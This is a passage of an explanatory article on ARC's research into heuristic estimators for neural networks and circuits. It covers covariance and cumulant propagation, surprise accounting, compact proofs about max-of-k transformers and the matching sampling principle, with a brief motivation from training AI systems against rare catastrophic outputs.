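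A programmer could pass the test on any finite list of problems by building the answers into the estimator, so Christiano and colleagues planned to keep a large private collection of problems for testing proposals. They believed that every exact estimator that existed at the time would accept spurious arguments for false conclusions. No estimator can pass for every quantity, because for some infinite sums a person can push the estimate as high or low as they like by choosing which terms to reveal.

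### From means to covariances

Christiano and colleagues suggest starting with circuits. Circuits are a simpler setting than number theory because they involve no general statements of the form "for every number", much as the logic of AND and OR is simpler than the logic of full mathematical proofs.

The simplest method treats all the values in a circuit as independent. Each random input bit is 1 with probability 1/2. For an AND gate, the method multiplies the probabilities that each input is 1. For an OR gate, it multiplies the probabilities that each input is 0 and subtracts the result from 1. It works through the circuit gate by gate to the output. The version for circuits that add and multiply ordinary numbers is called mean propagation, because it carries forward only the mean of each value.

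Christiano and colleagues try this on a circuit with three input bits. Its last gate is an XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Both inputs come from AND gates, and the method estimates that each AND gate outputs 1 with probability 3/8. If the AND gates are independent, the probability that exactly one outputs 1 is (3/8 × 5/8) + (5/8 × 3/8) = 30/64, or about 47%. But the circuit outputs 1 on only two of the eight possible inputs, 100 and 001, so the correct probability is 25%.

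The estimate is too high because the two AND gates share an input, so they tend to output 1 together. If each outputs 1 on three of the eight input combinations, both must output 1 on two of them, or 16/64 of the combinations. Assuming independence gives only 9/64.

Mean propagation does even worse when both inputs of a gate are the same value. Let z be a random number from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance (average squared distance from the mean) 1. The average of z × z is 1, but mean propagation multiplies 0 by 0 and returns 0.

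Covariance propagation corrects this by also carrying forward an estimate of the covariance of every pair of values. The covariance of X and Y is the difference between the expectation of their product and the product of their expectations, so

E[XY] = E[X] × E[Y] + Cov(X, Y).

For example, we can estimate the mean of the product (z₁ + z₂)(1 + z₂), where z₁ and z₂ are independent draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The factors have means 0 and 1, so mean propagation returns 0. But both factors contain z₂, which gives them a covariance of 1, so covariance propagation returns the correct answer, 1.

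The output of a multiplication gate may feed into another multiplication, so the method also needs the covariance of XY with other values. That depends on how three values vary together, which the covariances of pairs don't determine. Covariance propagation assumes that the values are jointly Gaussian, the extension of the bell curve to several variables. Then

Cov(XY, Z) = Cov(X, Z) × E[Y] + Cov(Y, Z) × E[X].

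One reason to choose the Gaussian is that it has the greatest entropy of all distributions with the given means and covariances. Entropy measures how spread out and unpredictable a distribution is, so the Gaussian adds as little extra structure as possible.

At each gate, the method deduces the mean and covariances of the output from a Gaussian model of the earlier values. The product of two Gaussian values is not Gaussian, so the method then projects the result back onto the simpler model by keeping only the mean and covariances and treating the output as Gaussian. Methods that alternate between these steps are called deduction-projection estimators. Their errors come from the information that each projection discards.

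For a circuit with n gates, tracking every covariance takes about n² steps. An argument can shorten this by listing the pairs of gates whose covariances matter, and the method then sets all other covariances to zero. The method combines several arguments by merging their lists. A formal heuristic argument can therefore be just a list of places in a circuit where the presumption of independence fails.

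### Cumulants

Covariances can miss a relation among three values. Suppose X and Y are the results of two fair coin flips, with heads counted as 1 and tails as −1, and let Z = XY. Any two of these three values are independent, so all the covariances are zero. Someone who knew only the means and covariances would estimate E[XYZ] as 0, but XYZ is always 1.

Cumulants measure relations of this kind. The first cumulant of a value is its mean, and the second cumulant of a pair is its covariance. The third cumulant is what remains of the expectation of a triple product after subtracting everything that the means and covariances account for:

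κ(X, Y, Z) = E[XYZ] − E[X]E[Y]E[Z] − Cov(X, Y)E[Z] − Cov(X, Z)E[Y] − Cov(Y, Z)E[X].

For the coins, it is 1. Higher cumulants follow the same pattern. To find the expectation of any product, one divides its factors into groups in every possible way, multiplies the cumulants of the groups in each division, and adds up the results.

If some of the values are independent of the rest, any cumulant that involves both sets is zero. Christiano and colleagues therefore extend the presumption of independence by treating an unknown cumulant as zero. For three values with known covariances, this amounts to the Gaussian assumption, since the third and higher cumulants of a Gaussian are all zero.

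Cumulant propagation applies this default throughout a circuit. An argument lists the groups of values whose cumulants the method tracks, and the method treats every other cumulant as zero. Tracking higher cumulants takes more computation. Christiano and colleagues say it keeps improving the estimates in practice, but they published no experiments. Wu and colleagues later used cumulants in their work on wide random networks.

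### Squares with negative averages

Cumulant propagation has five of the six properties. It does not respect proofs, even the very short proof that a square is never negative.

Suppose that X, Y and Z each have mean 0 and variance 1. The covariance of X and Y is 0.9, and so is the covariance of Y and Z. No argument lists the pair X and Z, so the method sets their covariance to 0. The estimate for the square of X − 2Y + Z is then

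1 + 4 + 1 − (4 × 0.9) − (4 × 0.9) + (2 × 0) = −1.2.

The missing covariance cannot be zero. X and Z are both so closely tied to Y that they must also be tied to each other, with a covariance of at least 0.62. Zero is a reasonable default when nothing is known about how X and Z are related, but here the other two covariances restrict how they can be related.

Replacing any negative estimate of a square with 0 would break linearity, because the estimates of the separate terms would still add up to −1.2. An average square of exactly 0 is also implausible, since it would mean that X − 2Y + Z is always 0. The replacement would also discard the information behind the estimate, since −1.2 and −100 would both become 0.

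Christiano and colleagues also object to ignoring the covariances that cause the trouble. If A, B, C and D have mean 0, and the covariances of A with B and of C with D are both 1, that is a strong reason to estimate E[ABCD] as 1 instead of 0. They worry that someone who starts ignoring such reasons may end up having to ignore almost all of them.

A better repair fills in the missing covariance using the distribution with the greatest entropy among those that match the known numbers. In this example, it gives

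Cov(X, Z) = Cov(X, Y) × Cov(Y, Z) / Var(Y) = 0.9 × 0.9 / 1 = 0.81.

The maximum-entropy guess treats X and Z as related only through Y, so the average square becomes −1.2 + (2 × 0.81) = 0.42. This guess never produces a negative average for the square of any polynomial in X, Y and Z. It also works for longer chains. Suppose five values in a row, y₁ to y₅, each have variance 1 and a covariance of 0.9 with their neighbors. Setting the other covariances to zero gives an average of −2.2 for the square of y₁ − y₂ + y₃ − y₄ + y₅, while the maximum-entropy guess gives about 1.06. For chains like this, the time needed to compute the guess grows only in proportion to the chain's length.

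For covariances, then, the problem is mostly speed, since tracking every pair avoids it but takes about n² steps. The problem is harder to fix for higher cumulants. Suppose X has mean 0, variance 1 and a fourth cumulant of 100, its third and fifth cumulants are 0, and nobody has tracked the sixth. Setting the sixth to zero makes the average of X⁶ equal to 1,515, but the other numbers imply that it must be at least 10,609. The estimated average of (100X − X³)² is then below −8,000.

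Maximum entropy doesn't help here, because no maximum-entropy distribution exists. One can start with a bell curve and move a tiny share of the probability to a very large value, chosen to produce the required fourth cumulant. As that share shrinks and the value grows, the entropy approaches that of the bell curve without reaching it, while the sixth cumulant grows without limit. In other cases a maximum-entropy distribution does exist, but Christiano and colleagues don't know how to approximate its predictions efficiently. For example, someone might know the joint distribution of every five of six variables, but not the sixth cumulant of all six.

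Neyman instead starts with an efficient algorithm that is linear, respects proofs, and works on boolean circuits. The algorithm collects every linear constraint that the arguments prove, such as "this circuit outputs 1 at least as often as that one". It then adds constraints that hold for any circuit. For example, the probability that a circuit outputs 1 must be the average of its probabilities when the first input is 0 and when it is 1. Finally, the algorithm uses a standard optimization method to find numbers that satisfy all the constraints, and extends them to the circuit in question.

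But Christiano and colleagues point out that this algorithm's estimates can change when someone adds an uninformative argument. The algorithm also skips any argument that isn't a proof of a linear constraint, so it couldn't use the kind of reasoning behind the estimate for twin primes.

Neyman also finds that the strongest requirement to respect proofs is incompatible with linearity, so no estimator should be expected to meet it. Under that requirement, a single general proof, such as that a circuit's output is never negative, would keep the estimate for every individual input at or above 0. Under the weaker requirement, someone has to supply a separate argument for each input, and a circuit with 100 input bits has about 10³⁰ inputs.

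### Errors that an estimator cannot predict

Linearity and respect for proofs still allow such an unsatisfactory algorithm, so the 2024 paper proposes also requiring that an estimator be unable to predict its own errors. The idea comes from probability theory. A forecaster who expects tomorrow's evidence to raise an estimate should raise it today.

Christiano and colleagues first turn this into a property that they call iterated estimation. Let Π′ be a set of arguments and Π a larger set that contains it. Then

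G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′).

In the square-root example, an estimator given only the argument about √101 returns 90.5. If asked to predict its estimate after also being given the argument about √102, it should again return 90.5. That later estimate will actually be 90, but the first argument doesn't indicate whether the estimate will rise or fall.

A related property, error orthogonality, also rules out predictions based on other estimates. The error in the estimate of Y should be uncorrelated with the estimate of any other quantity X:

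G((Y − G(Y | Π)) × G(X | Π₁) | Π₂) = 0,

where Π₁ and Π₂ contain only arguments that are also in Π. If the correlation were not zero, adding some multiple of the estimate of X would improve the estimate of Y. The restriction to arguments in Π is necessary. An estimator that has read the argument about √101 can easily predict that one without it, which returns 90, will be 0.5 too low on average.

Both properties are hard to use. A programmer could satisfy iterated estimation with a trick, by having the program detect questions about its own future output and return its current estimate. The properties also give little guidance to someone who hasn't written an estimator yet, because even the simplest equation that follows from them contains the estimator's own code.

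Christiano and colleagues therefore tried a version that requires the errors to be unpredictable across a known collection of problems, without referring to the estimator's estimates about itself. An estimator is accurate with respect to a predictor X if its error is uncorrelated with X across the collection. For example, let Y = 2c₁ + 3c₂, where c₁ and c₂ are independent numbers from a bell curve with mean 0. The estimate 3c₂ is right on average, and its size doesn't help predict its error. But the error is 2c₁, so the estimate is not accurate with respect to c₁.

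One way to combine arguments is to treat each argument's estimate as a predictor and use linear regression to find the weighted sum that fits best across the collection. The result is accurate with respect to every predictor.

Neyman tried regression on random logical formulas with ten variables and five clauses. Each clause fails for one in eight settings of its three variables, so the default probability that a random setting satisfies all five clauses is (7/8)⁵, or 51%. Neyman made one adjustment for each variable, based on where the formula negates it, and added the adjustments together. Across 10,000 formulas, the resulting estimates explained 78% of the variation in the true probabilities. But regression can return impossible values. If the true probability is 0.1, estimates of −0.2 and 0.4 have the same squared error.

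In other cases the weights are too hard to calculate. Christiano and colleagues considered the expected product of n jointly Gaussian values with mean 0. To find it exactly, one has to divide the values into pairs in every possible way, multiply the covariances of the pairs in each division, and add up the results. For 4 values there are 3 pairings, and for 20 there are about 655 million. An argument can provide a quick way to add up the results for a large, regular family of pairings. But combining two such arguments by regression requires knowing how many pairings they share. Christiano and colleagues proved that finding this number is at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula, which nobody knows how to do efficiently.

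An approximate version does better. It draws random pairings from one argument and checks how many also belong to the other. This is efficient unless the arguments are nearly redundant, as when two enormous families of pairings differ by only one. Christiano and colleagues conjecture that no efficient estimator can combine all arguments of this type with perfect accuracy, by regression or any other method.

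Regression also has trouble with counting the ways to assign people to jobs. Suppose there are three people and three jobs, and only one person-job pair is feasible. The number of complete assignments is 0, but the regression estimate is negative. Multiplying the two corrections, as in the earlier example, correctly gives 0. Christiano and colleagues find this method sensible, but it does not meet their accuracy criterion over tables of zeros and ones, and they know of no natural collection of tables for which it does.

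They also had no principled way to choose the collection of problems, although the choice affects which estimators count as accurate. They concluded that accuracy could not replace the original principle. They still think that a good estimator should be unable to predict its own errors, but they have no formal version that satisfies them. They are looking for a property that, together with linearity and respect for proofs, would rule out every unreasonable estimator.

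No known estimator has all six properties from 2022. In October 2024, Christiano and colleagues still described finding a reasonable estimator as an important and difficult open problem. In June 2026, ARC listed wide-ranging estimators among the things it still needed.

For neural networks, the 2024 paper suggests a narrower approach called activation modeling. Researchers would train a statistical model of the values inside one network and use it as the explanation. A simple version fits a Gaussian to each layer, much as covariance propagation does for a circuit. Christiano and colleagues expect that explaining arbitrary behavior would take a much richer type of model, which nobody has yet found. Training it would also require a score that rewards the model both for being consistent from one layer to the next and for explaining the behavior.

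## Measuring how much an explanation leaves unexplained

Since no person could read the explanation of a large network, a judge can't rely on whether it sounds convincing. A program that searches for explanations also needs a number to improve. In 2024 Jacob Hilton proposed such a number in a post for ARC. The method, called surprise accounting, measures how surprising a network's behavior remains once someone has an explanation for it, and adds the cost of the explanation itself:

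Total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation.

Both terms are in bits. An event with probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p) bits, so a fair coin landing heads has 1 bit of surprise, ten heads in a row have 10, and a certain event has 0. The surprise of an explanation depends on how many features of the network had to turn out a particular way for the explanation to hold. A feature that follows from something already in the explanation adds no surprise.

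### A circuit that always outputs TRUE

ARC's example is a boolean circuit with 8 input bits. All 8 bits feed into each of two trees of AND and OR gates. Each tree has four gates in the first layer, two in the next and one in the last, and a final gate combines the outputs of the two trees. Some connections have a NOT gate, which flips the bit. The circuit looks random, but it outputs TRUE on all 256 possible inputs.

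Without an explanation, the default guess is that each output is a coin flip. The probability of getting TRUE 256 times in a row is then 2⁻²⁵⁶, so the total surprise is 256 bits. A proof that checks every input also has 256 cases.

Someone might first notice that the final gate is an OR. This costs 1 bit, because the gate could just as easily have been an AND. An OR gate with two random inputs outputs TRUE three-quarters of the time, so the total falls to

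1 + 256 × log₂(1/0.75) ≈ 107.25 bits.

The NOT gates also have a pattern. Each connection in one tree has a counterpart in the other. Where the 8 inputs enter the trees, one connection in each pair has a NOT gate and the other doesn't. In the remaining 7 pairs, either both connections have a NOT gate or neither does. Each of these 15 facts, one per pair, counts as 1 bit.

The two trees therefore start from opposite values. If an AND gate in one tree corresponds to an OR gate in the other, their outputs are opposite too. If both gates are of the same kind, their outputs agree half the time, and the connection between the trees is lost at that point. Nobody has noticed a pattern in the gates yet, so the default guess is that the two cases are equally common. The correlation between the trees then halves at each layer, from −1 at the inputs to −1/8 at the final gate. This raises the probability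 of TRUE from 75% to 78.125%, and the total becomes

16 + 256 × log₂(1/0.78125) ≈ 107.17 bits.

So far, the 15 extra bits have barely paid for themselves. But there is one more pattern. Wherever one tree has an AND gate, the other has an OR gate. This costs 7 bits for the seven pairs of gates, and it means that opposite values stay opposite all the way through. The final gate receives a value and its negation, and one of the two must be TRUE. Nothing about the outputs is surprising any more, so the total is

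23 + 0 = 23 bits.

The last 7 bits removed about 91 bits of surprise, but only because the explanation already included the pattern of NOT gates. A search that judged each observation by its immediate effect might have discarded that pattern, because adding it had improved the total by less than a tenth of a bit.

Hilton built the circuit by choosing the first tree at random, making a negated copy of it, and joining the two with an OR gate. Once the first tree was chosen, this procedure fixed exactly the 23 features that the explanation lists, so there is little reason to look for a simpler explanation. The final explanation is also a proof, but the best explanation doesn't have to be one. If the circuit computed a cryptographic hash function, ARC would not expect to do better than treating its output as random.

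### What a judge learns from the score

The score penalizes padding. If someone adds that a certain gate is an AND, and this makes the outputs no easier to predict, the total rises by 1 bit. The score also penalizes explanations made to fit the data. A list of the circuit's 256 outputs would leave nothing unexplained, but the list would take 256 bits, so it would score no better than having no explanation at all. Similarly, a separate explanation for every position that the chess network has judged would add about as many bits as it saved. An account of how the network treats exposed kings might save more bits than it adds when applied to thousands of positions.

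A list is sometimes the best available explanation. When a network has memorized unrelated facts, ARC accepts a lookup table of those facts as good enough unless someone finds an explanation with lower total surprise.

The judge can also tell from a large remainder that the explanation is missing something, even without any idea what it is. Someone who knows only that the final gate is an OR would expect about 64 of the 256 outputs to be FALSE. If none are, 106 bits of surprise remain, equivalent to a coincidence with a probability of about 10⁻³².

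In this example, someone had already checked every input, so the behavior to be explained was certain. But a judge usually wants to know about inputs that nobody has tried. When a reader of the post raised this problem, Hilton suggested using samples to establish a weaker fact and then looking for the best explanation of that fact. Samples might show that the circuit outputs TRUE on at least 99% of inputs. The 23-bit explanation would probably still be the best, and it implies that the circuit outputs TRUE on every input, including those not sampled.

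### Proofs about a network that picks the largest number

The two terms of total surprise correspond to how long a proof is and how much it leaves open. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used these two properties to grade explanations of small trained networks. ARC funded the project.

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to read four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. This task is called max-of-k, here with k = 4. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of inputs. The researchers studied the weights of one network, then checked the others, and found that they all work in much the same way. The network attends more to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1, and copies what it attends to into its output.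 For the inputs 10, 20, 48 and 50, it attends about 12 times as much to 50 as to 48.

Each proof establishes a lower bound on a network's accuracy. It consists of a program that calculates the bound from the network's weights, and a written argument that the bound never exceeds the true accuracy, whatever the weights are. Gross and colleagues measured the length of a proof by the number of arithmetic operations the program performs.

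The longest proof runs the network on all 16.8 million possible inputs, which takes about 140 trillion operations and gives the exact accuracy. Gross told Filan (2025), in *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, that doing the same for 20 numbers would take roughly as long as training GPT-4. Proving that the accuracy is at least 0% takes no work. Running the network on half the inputs can prove an accuracy of at least about 50%, without any understanding of how the network works. A proof reflects some understanding if it proves a higher minimum accuracy than this kind of partial testing would for a proof of the same length.

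One much shorter proof relies on how the network averages the contributions of the numbers it reads. If the network is correct on certain simple sequences, each with at most three different numbers, it must also be correct on the sequences that combine them. This proof takes about 34 million operations and guarantees an accuracy of 95% on average. Even shorter proofs treat the parts of the network separately and assume that they combine in the worst possible way. These take about 2 million operations, and the best of them guarantees 70%. The strategies whose number of operations would grow most slowly for larger networks guarantee only about 30%.

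Gross and colleagues also counted how many numbers someone would still have to measure to describe the network's behavior, assuming the proof is right about the network's structure. The proof that checks every input leaves about a billion, one for each possible answer to each input. The 34-million-operation proof leaves about 16,000, and the shorter ones leave between 4,000 and 8,000. The shorter proofs therefore rely on more understanding of the network, but they guarantee less because that understanding is only approximately right.

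### Why noise makes proofs long

Much of the difficulty comes from small, patternless values in the weights. The network in effect multiplies four tables of weights together to compute how much attention each input number gets. One pattern in the result is about 620 times as strong as the next, and it gives larger numbers more attention. Most of the rest looks random, and Gross thinks removing it would make the network more accurate.

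It is hard to prove with little computation that this noise is harmless. Without multiplying out the tables, one has to put an upper limit on the noise in each table and assume that the errors reinforce one another as much as possible. In slides published by the Topos Institute (2024), one measure of the combined noise is about 1.8. Multiplying out only some of the tables gives an upper limit of 5.7, and treating every table separately gives 97, which is so large that the proof guarantees almost nothing.

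In this network, one could multiply out the tables. But Gross told Filan that most networks apply other functions between the tables, and a proof then has to consider all the ways those functions might interact. That can take as much work as running the network on every input. In early 2025 Gross was advising a project that applied similar methods to a small language model, and thought the guarantees would almost certainly be worthless. The aim was to find out which gaps in the researchers' understanding would add the most error to a proof.

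ARC concluded that provable guarantees are unworkable for large neural networks because it is too hard to prove that something has no structure. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, although a heuristic argument gives that estimate by treating the digits as random. ARC notes that people who study networks already reason this way. If a neuron that detects curves feeds into a later neuron, they may conclude that this helps the later one detect curves, without proving that no other neuron cancels the signal. Surprise accounting likewise adds nothing to an explanation's own surprise for assuming that there is no further structure, and counts only the structure that the explanation points out.

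In *max of k Heuristic Estimator*, Gabriel Wu (2024) applied this approach to a similar network that picks the largest of ten different numbers. Wu's method roughly follows the 34-million-operation proof but estimates the errors instead of proving limits on them. It summarizes each quantity's distribution by ten averages, one for each tenth of the distribution, and combines many of the quantities as if they were independent. The estimate took about three seconds on Wu's computer.

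The network gives the right answer a probability of 99.990% on average, and Wu's estimate was 99.992%. A guess of 100% would also have been very close, so Wu made 100 less accurate versions of the network by adding random noise to its weights. The estimates for these versions were about 2.5 percentage points too high on average. Wu was "somewhat satisfied" with this result. He had not used the estimator's performance to decide how to modify it.

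The guarantee from the corresponding proof was 4.6 points below the true accuracy. The two results are not directly comparable, since Gross and colleagues studied networks that read four numbers, and they counted right answers instead of averaging probabilities. The errors also differ, because a guarantee can be far too low but never too high, whereas someone who relied on Wu's estimates would usually have trusted the altered networks slightly too much.

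### The choice of reference class

In the circuit example, ARC counted 1 bit for noticing that the final gate was an OR, because it assumed that every gate was equally likely to be an AND or an OR. A reader objected that this assumption needs a justification, and that the count should also include the bits needed to say which gate is meant. Picking out one of the circuit's 15 gates would take about 4 more bits.

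Hilton agreed that the choice was somewhat arbitrary. The bit counts depend on a reference class, the set of circuits one imagines the actual circuit was drawn from. ARC's reference class contains circuits with random AND and OR gates, and NOT gates on random connections. If there were four equally common kinds of gate instead of two, the final gate would add 2 bits, as would each of the seven pairs of gates. The complete explanation would then total 31 bits instead of 23.

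This makes little difference here, because 31 bits is still far less than 256. It could matter more when two explanations have similar scores, or when someone has to decide whether anything is left to explain. Hilton wanted to allow explanations that use other reference classes, several at once, or even subjective ones that match no exact probability distribution, but conceded that the core problem was unresolved and that a paper ARC was then preparing would not resolve it. Christiano and colleagues had similar trouble choosing a collection of problems for their accuracy criterion.

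The score also depends on how many cases one counts. Adding the pattern of NOT gates to the explanation saves about 0.059 bits per input but takes 15 bits to describe, so it reduces the total only if there are at least 255 inputs. The circuit has 256. A network that reads text has no obvious total number of inputs, and counting more cases always favors a more detailed explanation. In its later overview, ARC called surprise accounting "an informal framework with many missing details".

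### Minimum description length

Another reader asked how surprise accounting differs from minimum description length, the principle that the best statistical model minimizes the length of its own description plus the length of the data when encoded with the model's help. ARC's post also compares surprise accounting to the Bayesian information criterion, a standard score that combines how badly a model fits the data with a penalty for each of its parameters.

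Hilton replied that surprise accounting and minimum description length share a basic idea but address different problems. Minimum description length starts from data and selects a model. If the data are the circuit's 256 inputs and outputs, it selects a much simpler circuit that ignores its input and always outputs TRUE. That circuit summarizes the data very well but doesn't explain why the original circuit behaves as it does. Surprise accounting takes the original circuit as given and scores explanations of its behavior.

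A judge needs the second kind of score because two chess networks might make the same forecasts in every game so far, one by evaluating positions well and the other by memorizing them. The shortest summary of their forecasts would be identical, but only the first network deserves trust in a new position.

Gross makes a related distinction for proofs. A short proof compresses the work of running a network on every input, but not necessarily the network itself. Researchers sometimes describe a network's internal values with a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active on any one input. This lengthens the description of the network but can still shorten the proof, because each input leaves less to work through.

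More recently, ARC has returned to using description length to give an estimator information about structure. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it. If a network has any strange property, its weights have a lower Kolmogorov complexity than random weights would. But the shortest program may be useless as an explanation. For example, a program could reproduce AlphaZero, a neural network that mastered board games without a training set, from just the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed, but it would have to repeat the whole training. ARC therefore suggests a sequence of programs, each longer than the last but faster to run.

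Kolmogorov complexity also fails to separate structure from noise. The shortest program that produces a random string is about as long as the string, even though the only important fact about the string is that it is random. ARC is therefore also interested in sophistication, which is roughly the length of the shortest program that describes a string's structure and leaves out the random details. This measure suits the max-of-k network, where an explanation should include the tendency to favor larger numbers but not every small error in the weights. ARC calls its ideas on this subject half-baked and says it does not fully understand a single nontrivial example.

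### When an explanation is complete

Lower total surprise is better, but a judge also needs to know when to stop looking for a better explanation. ARC's *AlgZoo*, a collection of very small trained networks, comes with a criterion for "full understanding", which is that the total surprise should be no larger than the number of bits of optimization that selected the model.

Choosing the best of 1,024 random networks applies 10 bits of optimization, because 1,024 is 2¹⁰. Training is much more selective, but it can't apply more bits of optimization than the weights take up. Suppose training selected for a behavior with about 20 bits of optimization. If the behavior would be a one-in-a-million coincidence in a random network, which is about 20 bits of surprise, the selection accounts for it. If the best explanation so far has a total surprise of 500 bits, the other 480 suggest that the explanation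 is missing some structure. In the circuit example, the surprise and the optimization are both 23 bits.

The choice of reference class matters somewhat less under this criterion, as long as both numbers use the same one. With four kinds of gate, Hilton's procedure would have fixed 31 bits' worth of features, and the explanation would also take 31 bits. But researchers still have to decide what counts as a random network and estimate how selective the training was. For a network with 10 parameters, ARC counted about 40 bits of surprise and could say only that this plausibly matched the amount of optimization.

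Even a very accurate estimate can fail this test. Wu set the limit for the max-of-k network at roughly its number of parameters (about 8,500), or less if the network would behave the same with slightly different weights. Wu had not done the full accounting but strongly suspected the argument exceeded the limit, even though its estimate for the original network was off by only 0.002 percentage points. Checking cases one by one would also fail for a deep network, because the number of cases grows exponentially with the number of layers and soon exceeds the number of bits in the weights.

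ARC has since put less emphasis on surprise accounting. It has increasingly worked toward estimates that are as accurate as random sampling for the same computing time, a goal it considers easier to achieve than full understanding.

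## Testing estimates against random sampling

When a network makes mistakes often, a judge can estimate its error rate by running it on random inputs and counting the mistakes. In 2025 ARC made this method the benchmark for its own research. An estimate deduced from a network's structure should be at least as accurate as the average of the random runs that fit into the same computing time.

Until then, ARC had no benchmark for deciding when an estimate was good enough. Nobody could fully test an estimator against the six properties from 2022, because two of them are still informal. Surprise accounting does give a score, but it depends on the choice of reference class. A comparison with sampling gives a number that other people can reproduce, and for some problems ARC can prove which method does better. Sampling is also hard to beat, because it works on any network and requires no understanding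 of it. In its latest overview, ARC describes an agenda that has developed considerably since then, partly because of this standard.

A judge could decide whether to trust an estimator by comparing its estimates with random sampling on events common enough to show up in the samples. If the estimates are close, the judge could then rely on the estimator for events too rare to sample, although accuracy on common events doesn't guarantee accuracy on rare ones.

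### Events too rare to sample

ARC wants these estimates for a way of training AI systems in which developers would build a detector that flags a model's output when it looks catastrophic. They would search for the kinds of inputs that trigger the detector most often, and train the model to trigger it less on those inputs. The detector could take far longer to run than the model, so developers might not be able to run it on every output after release.

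Both the search and the training require an estimate of how often the detector goes off. If it goes off on one input in a trillion, a million random runs will almost certainly never set it off, even after a change that makes catastrophes a hundred times more likely.

Knowing a system's structure can greatly reduce the number of runs needed to estimate how often a rare event happens. The detector from the first section goes off only when three independent one-in-a-million conditions hold at once. Measuring the conditions separately takes about 3 million runs to see each one once, compared with about 10¹⁸ to see the detector go off. At a million runs per second, that is three seconds instead of more than 30,000 years. One sighting of each condition gives only a rough estimate, but 100 million runs per condition, which would take five minutes in total, would give about 100 sightings of each.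 Each measured rate would then typically be off by about 10%, and their product by about 17%.

Measuring the conditions separately still uses sampling, but only for the parts. The saving comes from knowing how the parts combine.

### The matching sampling principle

The average of N random runs has an expected squared error of Var/N, where Var is the variance of the network's output. ARC writes the number of runs as 1/ε², so a tolerance of ε = 0.01 corresponds to 10,000 runs. The matching sampling principle is ARC's conjecture that a mechanistic estimate can be as accurate as sampling in the same time. "Mechanistic" is ARC's newer word for estimates it used to call deductive or heuristic.

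ARC's first version of the principle concerns a network M with weights θ and random input x. For every architecture there should be an estimator G, and for every choice of weights there should be an explanation π that is at most a constant factor longer than the weights. For every tolerance ε, the estimator should then meet three requirements:

1. It runs in time O(Time(M_θ)/ε²), which is the time for 1/ε² runs of the network, up to a constant factor.
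2. Its error satisfies (G(θ, π, ε) − E[M_θ(x)])² ≤ ε² Var[M_θ(x)].
3. It is mechanistic.

This version has a loophole because the explanation can contain the answer. If the chess network's average forecast is 0.53, π can be the number 0.53, and G can print it. Both bounds then hold even though nobody has learned anything about the network.

ARC closes the loophole by giving the network a second input c, which it calls the context. The estimator has to estimate the network's average output over x for a randomly chosen c, which the explanation can't depend on. The second requirement becomes

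E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² E_c[Var_x[M_θ(c, x)]].

In chess, c might be a starting position and x the random choices that determine how play continues. A context of only 40 bits has about a trillion possible values. If the network has a million weights, an explanation of similar length cannot store a trillion answers, so it has to contain something useful for many positions.

The bound applies to the average over contexts, not to each one. ARC considers a bound for every context unreasonable because a context could encode any computer program. The estimator would then have to predict the output of even the most difficult program, using an explanation written before that program was chosen.

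The principle depends on the word "mechanistic", which still has no formal definition. Without the requirement that a method be mechanistic, ordinary sampling would satisfy the principle, at least on average over its random draws. ARC says its researchers have clear enough opinions about particular methods for the principle to guide their work. Mathematicians can prove that a given algorithm meets the bounds on time and error, but they can't prove or refute the whole principle until someone defines "mechanistic".

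ARC believes the principle because it thinks a deviation too large to be chance must have a cause that an explanation can identify. Suppose a circuit reads 100 bits, and a simple argument predicts that it outputs 1 half the time. The true figure is 49%, which about 10,000 samples would reveal. One possible cause is that several gates share inputs, and an explanation can list those gates. Another is that only the first 10 bits affect the output, and the circuit happens to output 1 on 49% of their 1,024 combinations. In that case, the only fact the explanation needs is that the other 90 bits don't matter. The estimator can then get the exact answer by running the circuit on all 1,024 combinations, which takes about a tenth as long as sampling.

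This example also shows why ARC claims only that mechanistic estimates can match sampling in general. Suppose there is time for just 512 runs. The estimator checks half of the combinations and guesses 50% for the rest, which typically leaves an error of about 1.1 percentage points, compared with about 2.2 for sampling. The advantage is modest because the remaining combinations have no pattern to exploit. ARC expects much larger gains on trained networks, which have a lot of structure.

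The principle does not require the estimator to check that an explanation is true. For example, someone might have tried a huge number of random networks and kept the one whose average output was furthest from the expected value. An explanation could state this, but there might be no short way to confirm it. A version with checking would have to multiply the time allowed by the length of the weights, so for a million weights, one second would become more than eleven days. ARC prefers the version without checking, which suits a developer who produces the explanation during training better than a judge who receives one from a debater.

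Wu and colleagues call the conjecture bold and point out that, if it is true, a record of how two chess networks were trained would be enough to estimate how often the first beats the second, without having them play any games. The estimate would come from the rules of chess and the strengths and weaknesses of each network's strategies.

### Products of random functions

ARC first tested the principle on problems with no trained weights, where an estimator needs no explanation. One problem uses k random directions in n-dimensional space, each of which divides a sphere into a positive and a negative half. The task is to estimate the share of the sphere that lies in all k positive halves. This share is also the probability that all k neurons in a one-layer network are active at once.

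If k directions each pick out half of the sphere and the halves are unrelated, they all overlap on 2⁻ᵏ of the sphere, which is one-quarter for two directions. But if the two directions are 60 degrees apart, the overlap is one-third. With many directions, there are too many such relations to work out the share exactly.

ARC's estimator goes through the directions one at a time, starting with a function that equals 1 everywhere. At each step it multiplies the current function by a function that is 1 on the new direction's positive half and 0 elsewhere, then replaces the result with the closest polynomial of low degree. Like covariance propagation, this is a deduction-projection estimator, but it uses a polynomial instead of a bell curve. The degree is the largest d for which nᵈ does not exceed the number of samples the estimator has to match. In 100 dimensions, matching a million samples requires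 polynomials of degree 3.

The main difficulty was speed, because the obvious way to find the closest polynomial takes about 1/ε⁴ steps, or a trillion when sampling would use a million runs. ARC reduced this to roughly 1/ε² steps for each direction by writing the polynomials as combinations of Hermite polynomials, a standard family suited to bell curves.

ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* extends the approach to other problems that involve multiplying many random functions. One is counting the ways to satisfy a random logical formula whose clauses each contain three variables. Another is counting the ways to give everyone a different job they can do, when a random table shows who can do what. After each multiplication, the estimator keeps only some parts of the current product. Finding out exactly what the remaining functions will contribute would require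 doing the whole calculation, but the distribution they come from is known, so the estimator keeps the parts that functions of that kind are most likely to affect.

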